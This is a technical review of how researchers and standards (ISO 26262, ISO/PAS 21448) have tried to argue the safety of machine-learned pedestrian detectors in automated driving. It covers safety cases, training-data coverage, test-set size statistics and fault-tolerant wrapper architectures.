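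G6 includes a requirement that an updated version still safely handle every situation the old version handled safely, even if the new version is better on average. Retraining makes this very hard to guarantee.

The paper described several kinds of evidence for these goals, including tests on chosen classes of situations and plausibility checks while driving, such as checking that a person who appears in one image does not vanish from the next. It supplied none of this evidence, and Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann warned readers not to treat the example as a comprehensive safety case. They also left it to industry to agree on how much risk is acceptable.

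The logic also has a gap, because meeting G2 to G6 establishes G1 only if those five goals cover every cause that matters. They omit wrong labels, for example, which Willers and colleagues later included in their own list.

### Two attempts to tighten the argument

Gauerhof, Munk and Burton (2018), in *Structuring Validation Targets of a Machine Learning Function Applied to Automated Driving*, reorganised the safety case around the designers' intent. They pointed out that even a system free of internal faults may behave differently from that intent, and they traced this to three problems. Underspecification means that the function has to cope with more than anyone specified. A semantic gap arises when engineers rely on knowledge that they never documented or justified. A deductive gap, much like the insufficient models of Spanfelner and colleagues, arises from invalid assumptions between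 levels of the design and can lead the network to learn the wrong features.

For a pedestrian detector, this produced twelve sub-goals. Some concern the network and its data, but others concern the designers' knowledge, such as whether they have accurately described the classes of pedestrian. This is an improvement on the 2017 version, which took the detector's requirements as given. However, in Gauerhof's summary all twelve depend on the word "sufficient" or "sufficiently", with no numbers. An assessor could check that a team had addressed each point, but not whether it had done enough.

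In 2019, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, examined how much a test result is worth as evidence. They described the network by a contract. Whenever an input $i$ meets the assumptions $A$, the network's output $M(i)$ must meet the guarantees $G$. No network does so every time, so the claim is about a probability:

$$P\big(G(i, M(i)) \,\big|\, A(i)\big) > p$$

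Here $p$ is the performance that the contract demands. (The paper's own formula puts "for all inputs" in front of the probability. That can't be meant literally, because a network with fixed weights either meets the guarantee for a given image or does not.)

Developers cannot test every input. They calculate a score $E$ on a sample $s$, such as the share of tests passed, and infer the rest:

$$E(s) > \text{target} \;\Rightarrow\; P\big(G(i, M(i)) \,\big|\, A(i)\big) > p$$

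Burton and colleagues marked six "assurance claim points" in the safety case, where a step needs its own supporting argument. Two concern the whole car and cover whether the assumptions are valid and whether the performance required of the network is enough to keep the vehicle safe. The other four cover the training process, the training data, the test data and the test results. For the tests, developers have to show that the sample can expose faults, that it represents the inputs, and that the score correlates with real performance. They must also show that the result extends to inputs with unknown triggering events, which nobody knows to test for.

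The researchers tested this on pedestrians who are partly hidden, for example by a pushchair. They trained a small network on CityPersons, a collection of street scenes, and picked out ten of its feature maps (internal outputs that respond to particular patterns) that responded to the lower body. On 383 images from Munich, these maps responded 80 to 85 percent of the time when the lower body was visible. When the researchers masked the lower body, the figure fell to between 5 and 25 percent. They took this as a weakness, an "undue focus on lower body", that a count of missed and false detections would not have revealed.

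The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than that. A good detector may well have features that respond to legs, and these should become less active when the legs are covered. To show that the network relies too much on them, the researchers would have had to report how many of the masked people it missed, and they did not. In the paper's one illustration, the network still detects a woman whose lower half is masked. Their broader conclusion, that existing methods provide evidence of only limited value, rests more on their list of what a test score does not establish.

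Three of the five people who wrote the 2019 paper, including Burton and Gauerhof, worked at Bosch, as did Willers and colleagues and some of Spanfelner's group. So much of the thinking about functional insufficiencies in learned components came from one supplier, which may explain why it is so consistent.

### What the 2019 SOTIF document offered

While the Bosch papers started from the inside of the network, ISO/PAS 21448 started from the road. It calls its four groups of driving scenarios "areas" and gives each an aim:

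| | The system handles it safely | The system does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: keep or enlarge | Area 2: shrink to an acceptably small size by improving the function or restricting its use |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: no further role in the process | Area 3: shrink as far as an acceptable effort allows |

A dangerous scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2 when engineers discover it, and to Area 1 once they have dealt with it. ISO called the areas a mental model, which is fair because nobody can measure the size of Area 3 without knowing what is in it.

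Developers therefore need an indirect criterion. ISO's example is a minimum length of endurance run combined with a maximum number of observed failures. After $n$ kilometres without a dangerous failure, a carmaker can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about $3/n$ per kilometre. To show a rate below one per million kilometres, the carmaker has to drive the car about three million kilometres without a dangerous failure, on roads that represent its later use. Retraining the model would arguably mean repeating the whole test.

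In ISO's example of a triggering event, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for the vehicle ahead and brakes. ISO also describes a detector that classifies a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian, and software that then discards the detection because the speed is implausible for a pedestrian. Both steps are sensible, but together they make the car ignore a person. Neither step has to involve machine learning. ISO's countermeasure is a separate braking system whose sensing and processing do not depend on the detector.

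Salay and Czarnecki had objected that the draft had no counterpart to Part 6, and they thought the concepts in their own adaptation of Part 6 would readily extend to SOTIF cases. The published text still largely lacked a counterpart. ISO intended the activities to apply to components as well as whole vehicles, but only the stated objectives are binding, so a team can choose its own methods and claim compliance by arguing that it has met the objectives. Mohseni and colleagues found that the document treats a learned model as a black box and suggests improving its performance and robustness, which they called a very challenging task in itself.

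ISO also expects the functional and system specification to list all performance limitations, with their countermeasures, which is even harder to do for a trained network. Engineers can list the range of a camera or the resolution of a radar, but to list a network's limitations they would have to know in advance which images it will get wrong.

### From clauses to lists of causes

With two documents in force, researchers could organise their work by the standards' clauses or by the causes of a network's mistakes, and the second approach was becoming more common. At a February 2019 symposium, Frtunikj and Fürst (2019) argued in *Engineering Safe Machine Learning for Automated Driving Systems* that established safety processes work for rule-based software, but that learning from data raises "new and sometimes obscure safety challenges". They surveyed these challenges and suggested ways to address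 them.

In *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019), Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, most of whom worked at the functional safety consultancy exida, defended the existing clauses of ISO 26262. They assigned each machine learning activity to a "work product", a document the standard already requires. They argued that a new standard would take a long time to negotiate and might contradict the existing ones, and that learned software has to run alongside conventional software on the same safety-related hardware. They criticised earlier proposals, including Salay and Czarnecki's, for starting only at the software level. By that stage the hardware may be fixed, and a design that needs two different networks may have no processor for the second.

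The paper ignores the boundary between malfunctions and hazards that arise without a fault. In its example of a lane-keeping system, the hazard analysis includes the car detecting the lane incorrectly because of the model's limitations, such as when it encounters a new pattern. Strictly, ISO 26262's definition of a hazard excludes this, but the paper applies the standard's usual steps anyway. The safety goal is to prevent lane departure, and two networks with separate cameras vote on where the lane is. A safety analysis then finds that the networks have similar structures and the same training data, so they are likely to fail on the same images, and it recommends replacing one of them. This is a real benefit of a disciplined process, since two networks and two cameras could easily have passed for redundancy.

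The same example also omits any requirement for the car to slow down or hand over control when it meets a new road scene. Its four functional safety requirements cover recognising new scenes, sending them to a server, updating the model and returning it to the vehicle. A much later entry on field monitoring does mention degrading the function. Radlak and colleagues offered the examples only as illustrations and called the proposal preliminary. They had not validated it on a real product, and they left pass and fail criteria out of its scope.

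Mohseni and colleagues, from Texas A&M University and the chipmaker NVIDIA, took headings such as design specification and testing from the standards and listed techniques from machine learning research under them. They also described the SOTIF areas in terms of data. Their example of unknown unsafe situations was inputs unlike the training data, and their example of known unsafe situations was inputs from outside the car's intended operating conditions. These examples are convenient because software can try to detect unusual inputs, but they cover only part of each area. Glare, for instance, is a well-known problem that can occur within the intended conditions.

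Because they thought inherently safe AI was far off, they concentrated on making models more robust and on catching errors while the car drives. A conventional monitor detects faults such as a software crash or a passing hardware error. A monitor for a learned component has to detect wrong outputs even when nothing has broken and the model's confidence is high. One method they cite estimates the uncertainty of a steering network by running it 128 times with random variations, which is a heavy load for a car's computer.

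Willers and colleagues described nine "safety concerns" and matched them with ten kinds of mitigation, instead of working from the clauses. They used "concern" to mean an underlying issue that either causes a functional insufficiency or makes the system hard to assess. The insufficiency stays hidden until a triggering event occurs. Together, the insufficiency and the event produce a wrong output, which may make the car behave dangerously.

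The definition covers two kinds of problem. Training data without night scenes can make a network miss people at night. Test images that closely resemble the training images can keep developers from discovering this failure, though they don't cause it. A failure analysis that starts from wrong outputs, like the one in ISO 26262, would tend to overlook the problem with the test images.

Some wrong outputs also matter more than others. If a car travelling at 30 km/h fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away, the miss will almost certainly have no consequences. A miss in a single image is often harmless too, because tracking software can fill in the missing detection, but several misses in a row are much more serious. The man in the dark coat may therefore be in no danger until the detector has missed him repeatedly at close range.

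Willers and colleagues also saw a problem with the SOTIF method itself. Engineers describe triggering events in human terms, such as glare or a skateboard, but a network responds to patterns of pixel values, and the patterns that mislead it may not correspond to anything a person would call a difficult scene. If so, engineers could analyze scenarios thoroughly and still miss the events that mislead the network.

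Gauerhof and co-workers sorted the misses and false alarms of one pedestrian detector into ten categories, which they could link to triggering conditions. They did this by looking for errors that recurred through a video sequence. Because a street scene changes only gradually, a recurring error is probably related to the scene, while an isolated error is more likely to reflect a lack of robustness. The method can identify unknown triggers only after they have caused the network to make mistakes. The ten categories also apply only to that network and one set of videos.

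The papers disagreed about whether deliberate manipulation of inputs is a safety concern. Mohseni and colleagues treated it as a matter of security, and ISO likewise excluded attacks from SOTIF. Willers and colleagues counted it as a safety concern because an attacker can put a sticker on an object in the street without hacking into a vehicle. The camera receives a misleading image whether or not someone intended it, and the network cannot detect the intent.

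*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) refined the earlier work and extended its list to fourteen concerns. Some of the growth may come from dividing old entries more finely. Still, a safety case that argues cause by cause, as Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann proposed, can be no more complete than its list of causes. Willers and colleagues also did not specify how much mitigation of a concern is enough. They wrote that in many cases nobody can derive the threshold analytically, and they looked to standardisation to collect the experience needed to set one.

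## How the papers treated dependence on training data

Several of the causes in these lists concern data. When data replace a specification, a gap in the data has the same effect as a missing requirement but is harder to notice. A reviewer can read a requirements document and check whether it covers snow. Training and test images usually come from the same cameras, routes and months, so if nobody drove in snow, neither set contains any and the detector still passes its tests. In 2019, Burton and colleagues listed this problem among the weaknesses of test data as evidence, noting that a test set is likely to share the training set's biases.

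### How data can mislead

Koopman and Wagner named inductive learning, which draws general rules from examples, as one of five challenge areas in testing autonomous vehicles. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, published the same year, Varshney explained the underlying difficulty more generally, defining safety as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities are known, and epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about those probabilities. Training reduces the average loss on the examples, which addresses only risk.

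The training examples may come from a different distribution than the inputs the system will receive. Developers may not be able to find out which distribution they sampled, and if they can't, they can't use the statistical methods that correct for the difference.

Coverage can be incomplete even when the training examples come from the right distribution, because inputs in large regions of the input space may be too improbable to appear. The model's outputs in those regions depend entirely on its inductive bias, which is how that type of model tends to fill gaps.

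Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann gave two examples of improbable inputs that matter for safety: children who suddenly appear on the road and cars about to lose traction. A representative sample of ordinary driving contains few such cases. If one image in 100,000 shows a child running out, a sample of a million images has only ten such images.

Salay and Czarnecki wrote that a model can overfit in two ways, by capturing details incidental to the training set or to the training environment. A separate test set reveals the first kind of overfitting, but it reveals the second only if its data come from a different environment.

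Distributional shift can make a good data set out of date. Salay and Czarnecki's example was a cityscape that changes slowly until the trained model no longer fits it. Burton and colleagues used the term more loosely in 2019 to include critical situations that are too rare in the training data. It is better to treat the two separately, because developers can collect rare cases before release but have to watch for later changes while the cars are in use.

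The remaining problems, goals G5 and G6 in the 2017 safety case, concern equipment. Salay and Czarnecki gave the example of training images taken by a camera at a different angle from the one on the car. Hidden dependence on a sensor's type or mounting is harder to find because the original car works well. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann warned that errors in a later variant may not show up in development or regression tests (repeats of earlier tests after a change).

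A calculation, not taken from the papers, shows how this could happen. On a flat road, the feet of a person 20 metres away appear at about twice the angle below the horizon from a truck camera 2.5 metres above the ground as from a camera 1.3 metres up. A network trained on images from the lower camera to estimate distance by how low the feet appear would place the person about 10 metres from the truck. This is one reason to take seriously the SMILE participants' question about using images from car height to train a truck's system.

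### Coverage weighted by risk

Salay and Czarnecki addressed dependence on training data mainly through the data set requirements in the second half of 6.4.1ML. They required the data to be "adequately representative" of the input space, which they defined as covering the input domain sufficiently and giving higher-risk inputs more representation, so that the model makes fewer errors on them.

The second condition agrees with Varshney's view of loss functions. A standard loss depends only on the model's answer and the label. Varshney pointed out that the harm an error does to people may also depend on the input, so the loss should be $L(x, f(x), y)$ instead of $L(f(x), y)$. Developers can give a missed pedestrian at close range more weight in training than a distant one, or include more images of nearby pedestrians, which has a broadly similar effect.

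A data set with extra high-risk cases is not statistically representative, so an error rate measured on it is not the error rate on the road. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with software that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. Its accuracy is 94 percent on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86 percent on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. With the actual ratio in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, it is 90.7 percent.

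Both testers could get the right answer by weighting their results. If a share $\pi_k$ of real inputs belongs to group $k$, and the model's error rate in that group is $R_k$, the overall error rate is

$$R = \sum_k \pi_k R_k$$

Risk-weighted coverage still allows a valid estimate if developers record which group each image belongs to and know how common each group is, because they can then correct for the weighting. Salay and Czarnecki did not discuss this correction. It matters most for the test set, since their requirements cover training, validation and test data together, and the three have different purposes.

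They borrowed input partitioning from black-box testing to decide what to cover. Engineers choose characteristics of the input, such as weather and time of day, divide the input domain by each, and select samples from different combinations. All the inputs in a partition should lead to similar behaviour. The number of combinations grows quickly, and ten characteristics with four values each give more than a million. The objection that Willers and colleagues raised about triggering events also applies here, since a network may not treat all the images in a partition alike.

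### The seven requirements for data and training

Part 6 had no clauses on collecting data or training a model, so Salay and Czarnecki wrote new ones. These seven cover data sets (MLDS), training (MLTR), and validation and testing (MLVT):

| Requirement | What developers must do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| MLDS1 | Collect a data set for training, validation and testing | How much data to collect |
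| MLDS2 | Verify that the data set meets the data set requirements | Whether those requirements are good enough |
| MLDS3 | Analyse and quantify uncertainty in the data, including sensor noise and differences between the training and test distributions | How to quantify what nobody knows |
| MLTR1 | Assess whether the training procedure deals adequately with platform differences, distributional shift, safety in the loss function, and overfitting | What counts as adequate |
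| MLTR2 | Build the partial specifications into training "to the extent possible" | How far that is |
| MLVT1 | Specify how to divide the data into training, validation and test sets | Whether the sets must be independent |
| MLVT2 | Validate the trained model to judge how well it generalises and to choose its settings | How well it must generalise |

MLVT1 is weak because a team could satisfy its wording with a written procedure that splits neighbouring video frames between the training and test sets. MLTR1 is the most useful of the seven because it requires a team to address four specific ways training can go wrong. However, it requires only an analysis, and an assessor would have to decide whether the analysis is good enough.

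For MLDS3, Salay and Czarnecki divided the cases missing from a data set into two kinds. A "known unknown" is similar enough to a known example that software can derive its label. For instance, a generative network can add snow to a summer street scene without changing the pedestrian's label. All other missing cases are "unknown unknowns". They suggested looking for these with simulations of rare events, generated images near the boundary of a category, and two different autopilots in the same car, whose disagreements would point to difficult scenes.

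Developers could also argue that nearly all safety-relevant cases are known or known unknowns. A novelty detector in the car would then recognise unforeseen situations and trigger an emergency fallback. This argument is hard to support because it depends on a claim about cases nobody has thought of.

Another suggestion was to have cars save images on which the model has low confidence, so that developers can add them to the training data. Varshney's paper gives a reason for caution, which Salay and Czarnecki acknowledged. Many classifiers treat an input as uncertain if it lies close to the boundary between two classes. In a region without training examples, inductive bias determines where that boundary lies, so the distance to it means little. A car may therefore fail to save the images most needed for training. Varshney recommended that a person always examine rare combinations of features,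 which is possible for a medical diagnosis but not for a car that has to brake within a second.

Varshney also suggested borrowing the idea of a safety margin. Let $s$ stand for the unknown distribution of inputs, $R(f, s)$ for the risk of model $f$ under that distribution, and $R^*(s)$ for the lowest risk that any model could achieve if $s$ were known. Developers would then choose the model that minimises

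$$\max_s \big( R(f, s) - R^*(s) \big)$$

This protects against the worst distribution considered but usually lowers average performance. Someone still has to choose which distributions to consider, and there is no protection against any that are left out.

In 2017, Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann proposed three coverage criteria as evidence that the training data reflect the environment. There should be enough data to provide a statistically relevant spread of scenarios and to stabilise the network's weights. The data should cover known critical scenarios, some of which developers would have to seek out or synthesise. Finally, developers should minimise unknown critical scenarios by combining systematic partitioning with statistical coverage.

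These 2017 criteria overlap with Salay and Czarnecki's 2018 requirements but make data volume a separate condition. The 2018 requirements instead tie the amount of data to the risk of each kind of input, and they also require checking the result. The volume criterion is the easiest to misuse, because weights can stabilise on a very large data set that contains no night scenes.

### How many test images are enough?

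The following arithmetic is the author's own and does not come from the papers of 2016 to 2020. Suppose developers want to show that a detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians, using test images that each contain one pedestrian. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent images is $(1-p)^n$. For 95 percent confidence, a detector right at the limit must have at most a 5 percent chance of passing by luck:

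$$(1 - 0.0001)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 29{,}956$$

So the developers need to test the detector on about 30,000 images without a miss. That number is three divided by the limit, as in the endurance run example. A test that allows one miss needs about 47,400 images. The detector also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true miss rate is 1 in 20,000, which is half the limit, it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 30,000 images without a miss.

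A large company can afford to collect 30,000 test frames, which a camera recording 30 frames a second produces in under 17 minutes. But those frames are not independent. If pedestrians appear one at a time and each stays in view for ten seconds, the recording contains only 100 people. In the extreme case, where the detector either finds a person in every frame or misses that person throughout, the test amounts to 100 trials. Even if the detector misses no one, the test then shows only that the miss rate is below about 3 percent, which is 300 times the intended limit.

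Distributional shift also invalidates the calculation, even when the images are independent. Suppose all 30,000 images show daylight scenes, in which the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 100,000. At night it misses 1 in 100, and a tenth of the pedestrians it encounters are out at night. Overall it misses about 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit, yet it has a 74 percent chance of passing the test. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, gives the same bound with the caveat that it does not establish robustness to distributional shift.

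Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, measured both effects. They combined four networks into a detector that finds cars in lidar data, and had it reject any detection about which the networks were too uncertain. They chose the uncertainty threshold so that wrong detections would stay below a set share of the accepted ones, then kept the same threshold under other conditions. (They measured false detections and not missed cars, but the statistics are the same.)

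With a threshold chosen in clear weather to keep the share of wrong detections within 10 percent, the average share was 9 percent in clear weather and 17 percent in rain. A common measure of how well the uncertainty score separates right from wrong detections did not fall in the rain, so a team that relied on it would have missed the problem. Some thresholds chosen for a stricter limit of 1 percent still met it when conditions changed, but they rejected at least 71 percent of the correct detections.

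Patel and Jung then examined how much their data could prove. Of their 240 comparisons between conditions, 168 gave a definite answer when they counted every frame as independent, but only 5 did when they counted each recorded sequence once. Choosing a threshold at the 1 percent limit takes at least 299 independent units, and the validation part of nuScenes, a widely used public data set, has 150 scenes. Their own rain result comes from 24 scenes, so its confidence level isn't guaranteed either. Researchers often report results on such data sets to a tenth of a percentage point, but the number of frames overstates how much evidence there is.

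### What the early papers left vague

None of the early papers stated when coverage is enough. Salay and Czarnecki wrote "adequate", and Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann wrote "sufficient". A target error rate would at least determine the minimum size of the test set, but the rate has to come from a judgement about acceptable risk for the whole car. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for likewise assuming that someone has already derived target rates for the learned component, when no one has done so for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions (Level 3).

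The papers also did not specify who should choose the partitions. If the team that trains the model also lists the conditions, anything it overlooks will be missing from the training data, the test data and the coverage report. Wiesbrock proposes that testers work independently of the developers. The testers would describe the operating domain as a structured list of objects and conditions, give each a probability, and state how they depend on one another, for example that it is warmer in summer. Software would then complete the probability model, which the testers could use to draw representative test cases and calculate when to stop testing.

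Wiesbrock's worked example is a train, and a railway line is much easier to describe than a city street. The method also replaces the question of who sets the partitions with that of who sets the probabilities. This is still an improvement, because an assessor can compare a stated probability with traffic statistics.

Labels received the least attention. Under MLDS2, developers must check the data against the data set requirements, but Salay and Czarnecki defined those in terms of coverage and set no limit on wrong labels. In the example above, a label error rate of 1 in 1,000 would be ten times the rate allowed for the detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian the annotators missed, someone can investigate the apparent false alarm, but if the detector also misses that pedestrian, the test counts the image as correct.

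Patel and Jung ran into this problem on KITTI, another public data set. One of their thresholds accepted 1,536 apparently wrong detections within the camera's view. These detections hardly overlapped any labelled car and did not overlap any labelled object of another class. Some may have been real cars without labels, but Patel and Jung did not measure how many.

### Data set safety work in 2025 and 2026

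More recent work treats the data set as a product with its own requirements, design and tests. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) applies established safety analyses to data. One is the hazard and operability study, in which engineers go through a design with guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong". "No" might lead them to notice that the data contain no pedestrians at night. Another is the fault tree, which traces an accident back to a possible deficiency in the data. Unlike MLDS2, these methods give a team a systematic way to look for gaps, but they depend on the experts who apply them.

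Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm also give example requirements with numbers. A real-world test set must have at least 2,200 frames. The training and validation sets for a network that labels every pixel must have at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. No annotated pedestrian may be more than 70 percent hidden.

Anyone can check these requirements, which is an improvement on "adequate", but the paper does not derive the numbers. Even if all 2,200 frames were independent and free of errors, they would show only that the error rate is below about 1 in 730. The limit on hidden pedestrians is also an odd safety requirement, because it would accept a data set in which every pedestrian is fully visible but reject a sample of someone stepping out from behind a van, 80 percent hidden. An assessor would have to ask why each number was chosen. That should be easier with the two-way link between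 every AI safety requirement and its data set requirements, which *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes as a critical emphasis of ISO/PAS 8800.

The biggest improvement on the 2018 requirements concerns how data is divided between training and test sets. Abbaspour and colleagues count independence among the safety properties of a data set, and they give neighbouring video frames in the training and test sets as a typical violation. They describe a method that finds near-duplicate images by comparing short digital fingerprints. They also cite a study of nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another public data set, which found that the training and test sets often cover the same places. Software that maps roads from sensor data performed significantly worse when the researchers separated the sets by location, although either division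 would have satisfied MLVT1.

Abbaspour and colleagues use large pretrained models to look for annotation errors, which allows far more labels to be checked than people could review. However, the checking model may miss the same partly hidden people that the detector misses.

For distributional shift, the papers recommend monitoring in the car. While the car is driving, the software has no labels, so it has to rely on indirect signs, such as a change in the network's internal features or a drop in its confidence. These signs can show that the inputs have changed, but not whether the detector now makes more mistakes. In Patel and Jung's rain test, the typical uncertainty scores of right and wrong detections hardly moved, although the share of wrong detections nearly doubled. They leave to future work whether a monitor of those scores would have detected the increase.

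## Where the papers would have allowed machine learning in a vehicle

Nobody could show that a data set was good enough, so several of the researchers also tried to limit how much of a car's safety could depend on one. Their limits concern which jobs a learned component may do and what has to surround it for when it is wrong.

### Programming what engineers can specify

Salay and Czarnecki's requirement MLIN1 says that before using any learned component, developers must assess whether the safety requirement needs machine learning. If a programmed component can acceptably meet the requirement, they must use one. The main criterion is whether they can specify the requirement completely. In the earlier examples, developers may therefore use learning to detect pedestrians but must program obstacle detection. If one component does both, they should consider splitting it into a learned part and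 a programmed part.

Sometimes a stricter requirement removes the need for machine learning. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a car that detects all obstacles also detects all pedestrians, without identifying which ones they are. That is enough if the car only has to avoid people. The car does need to recognize pedestrians if it can't avoid both of two obstacles and has to choose which to hit, or if its planner is meant to leave pedestrians extra room because their next move is hard to predict.

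The stricter requirement makes the car brake more often. A car that stops for every obstacle also stops for a drifting cardboard box, and the car behind may rear-end it. Salay and Czarnecki allowed the substitution only if the function remained acceptable, which could rule out the stricter requirement on a busy street.

MLIN1 also depends on whether engineers can specify a function, not on which version of it is safer. Suppose a programmed obstacle detector misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 and a learned one misses 1 in 10,000. If both rates are acceptable, MLIN1 requires the programmed detector, even though it misses more obstacles. Developers can inspect the programmed detector and may trust its measured rate more, but that would justify the choice only if the gap between the two rates were small.

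Salay and Czarnecki wanted developers to ask whether a programmed component could do the job before choosing a learned one, and to ask again when a learned component failed a test.

### The advice against end-to-end learning

End-to-end learning uses one network for everything from raw sensor data to steering, so the system can't be split into components. In 2016, Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA trained such a network to steer a car, without separate software for detecting lanes or planning a path. Salay and colleagues acknowledged these kinds of successes in 2017 but recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end learning.

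The main objection to end-to-end networks was that Part 6 of ISO 26262 treats a software architecture as a hierarchy of interacting components. This lets assessors understand a complex system one component at a time, and lets formal methods combine results about the components into a result about the whole. An end-to-end network has no such components. Researchers may find groups of neurons that seem to detect lanes, but nobody designed them, and retraining on slightly different data can rearrange them arbitrarily. A safety case might therefore rely on a "lane detector" that no longer exists in the next version. The network has layers with fixed connections, but Salay and colleagues regarded these as little more than a generic platform, since training supplies the actual function.

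They added that end-to-end learning sometimes needs exponentially more training data than a system with a programmed architecture. The same problems can occur within a single component if it is too large. Part 6 tells developers to keep components small and focused, but the complexity of an opaque network is hard to judge.

The argument from retraining works against treating structure found inside a network as an architecture, but it is weaker against a design in which engineers fix what some intermediate outputs represent, such as a list of detected objects, and train everything together. These outputs keep their meaning when the network is retrained, so engineers can test them separately, although later layers may use information that bypasses the list. Salay and colleagues did not discuss this design, and the 2018 report excluded end-to-end learning.

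In 2017, Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann raised a different objection, arguing that the narrower a learned function's task is, the more specific its performance criteria can be. For an object detector, developers can set a miss rate at a given distance. For a network that does everything from combining sensor data to braking, the requirement is something like "avoid collisions with other vehicles", which is abstract and much harder to turn into a measurable test. Crash rates can be measured only after a fleet has driven a very long way.

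### Learning before release and learning on the road

Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann also considered when the learning takes place. Engineers can validate a component as part of the release if it stops learning before then (offline learning). A component that keeps learning while the car drives (online learning) may soon differ from the one they validated. The cars can also learn centrally, all from the same data, or separately, in which case they gradually diverge.

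They judged online learning in individual cars the hardest to validate, unless engineers could define a sufficiently complete set of limits within which the car stays safe. They expected the first production systems to use components trained offline and centrally for well-specified detection tasks, with other sensors used to check that the results were plausible.

Their example of online training was reinforcement learning, but a component can also learn by reinforcement before release. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes doing this in a simulator. An automated critic also flags poor driving by the fleet, and Waymo generates better alternatives as training data. A new version goes into the cars only after testing in simulation and a safety review. Under the 2017 classification, this is offline, central learning, even though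 much of the data comes from cars on the road.

### What Part 6 asks for when a component fails

A component with a narrow task still makes mistakes. Salay and colleagues thought it unlikely that better training data alone could make the error rate low enough at a high ASIL, because the number of possible inputs grows so quickly with the number of ways in which they can vary. They concluded that the standard must require fault tolerance. Clause 7.4.14 of Part 6 lists six mechanisms for detecting errors, which Salay and Czarnecki assessed a year later:

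| Mechanism | Example | Does it work for a learned component? |
|---|---|---|
| Range checks | Reject a negative distance | Yes |
| Plausibility check | Compare the output with another sensor | Within the partial specification |
| Detection of data errors | Checksums on stored values | Within the partial specification |
| External monitoring | A separate device that watches the software | Within the partial specification |
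| Control flow monitoring | Check that program steps run in the right order | Yes |
| Diverse software design | Two different versions of a function | Yes. Developers can vary the model and the training data |

The conclusion about data errors looks too pessimistic, because a checksum can detect a change in a stored weight even without a definition of a pedestrian.

Clause 7.4.15 covers what happens after the software detects an error. Salay and Czarnecki found all four of its mechanisms, listed in the earlier table on error handling, applicable. However, correcting codes and static recovery do little about learned mistakes, which leaves graceful degradation and redundancy. A correcting code can repair a flipped bit in a weight, but not a weight that came out badly in training. Static recovery, for instance by repeating a calculation, gives the same wrong answer for the same image.

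### Five ways to wrap a pedestrian detector

Salay and Czarnecki described several architectures for "wrapping" a component that developers can't make safe enough by rigour alone, or can't afford to.

In an ensemble, several models classify the same image and vote. The models should be of different types, so that one may be right where another is wrong.

A safety envelope is an architecture that implements the stricter requirement. A programmed component detects obstacles and alone provides the safety-critical output. The learned component runs beside it and can improve the driving only within the limits that the programmed component sets. Salay and Czarnecki gave the aim as a "zero error rate", but no obstacle detector achieves this on a real road, as the radar brake's errors with gully covers showed.

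The Simplex pattern comes from control engineering. The car uses the learned model $M$ as long as its confidence $c(I)$ in the answer for input $I$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. Otherwise it uses a conservative classifier $S$ that engineers have verified:

$$F(I) = \begin{cases} M(I) & \text{if } c(I) \ge \tau \\ S(I) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In their example, $S$ labels every object under 8 feet tall a pedestrian. That rule would be unrealistic if applied all the time, but it is a cautious way to settle doubtful cases. It can't help when the model is wrong with high confidence, or when the software never separated a person from the background, because then there is no object to measure.

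A run-time check compares the component's inputs and outputs with its partial specification. If an input violates the precondition, the car should not rely on the output, and if the output violates the postcondition, the component has made an error. A monitor developed to a high ASIL can then disable the function and bring the car to a safe state.

In a gated architecture, a programmed version of the partial specification gets the first try, and the learned model sees only what is left:

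$$F(I) = \begin{cases} \text{yes} & \text{if } I \models C_{suf} \\ \text{no} & \text{if } I \not\models C_{nec} \\ M(I) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Salay and Czarnecki called the partial specification "guaranteed to be reliable" where it applies, which is hard to reconcile with their admission that its conditions hold only with high likelihood. The difference matters because the gate overrules the model. If the car overestimates the distance to a 1.8-metre-tall person by 40 percent, the person appears to be about 2.5 metres tall, and the gate rejects them before the model runs. The gate would also contain little besides the height rule, since nobody can fully specify a leg or an arm.

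### Do diverse networks fail independently?

Redundancy protects only against errors that the redundant parts don't share. In 2017, Salay and colleagues proposed pedestrian recognisers with different models and different training sets, whose disagreement would reveal a possible failure. If each recogniser misses a share $p$ of pedestrians, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, both miss the same person, with no disagreement to reveal it, at a rate of

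$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

(The formula is standard statistics and not from the paper.) With $p = 0.01$, a correlation of 0.1 raises the rate from 1 in 10,000 for independent misses to about 1 in 900. Correlation also makes majority voting less reliable. A majority vote among three independent networks that each miss 1 percent of pedestrians would miss about 0.03 percent. If half of each network's misses involve people whom all three miss, the figure rises to 0.5 percent.

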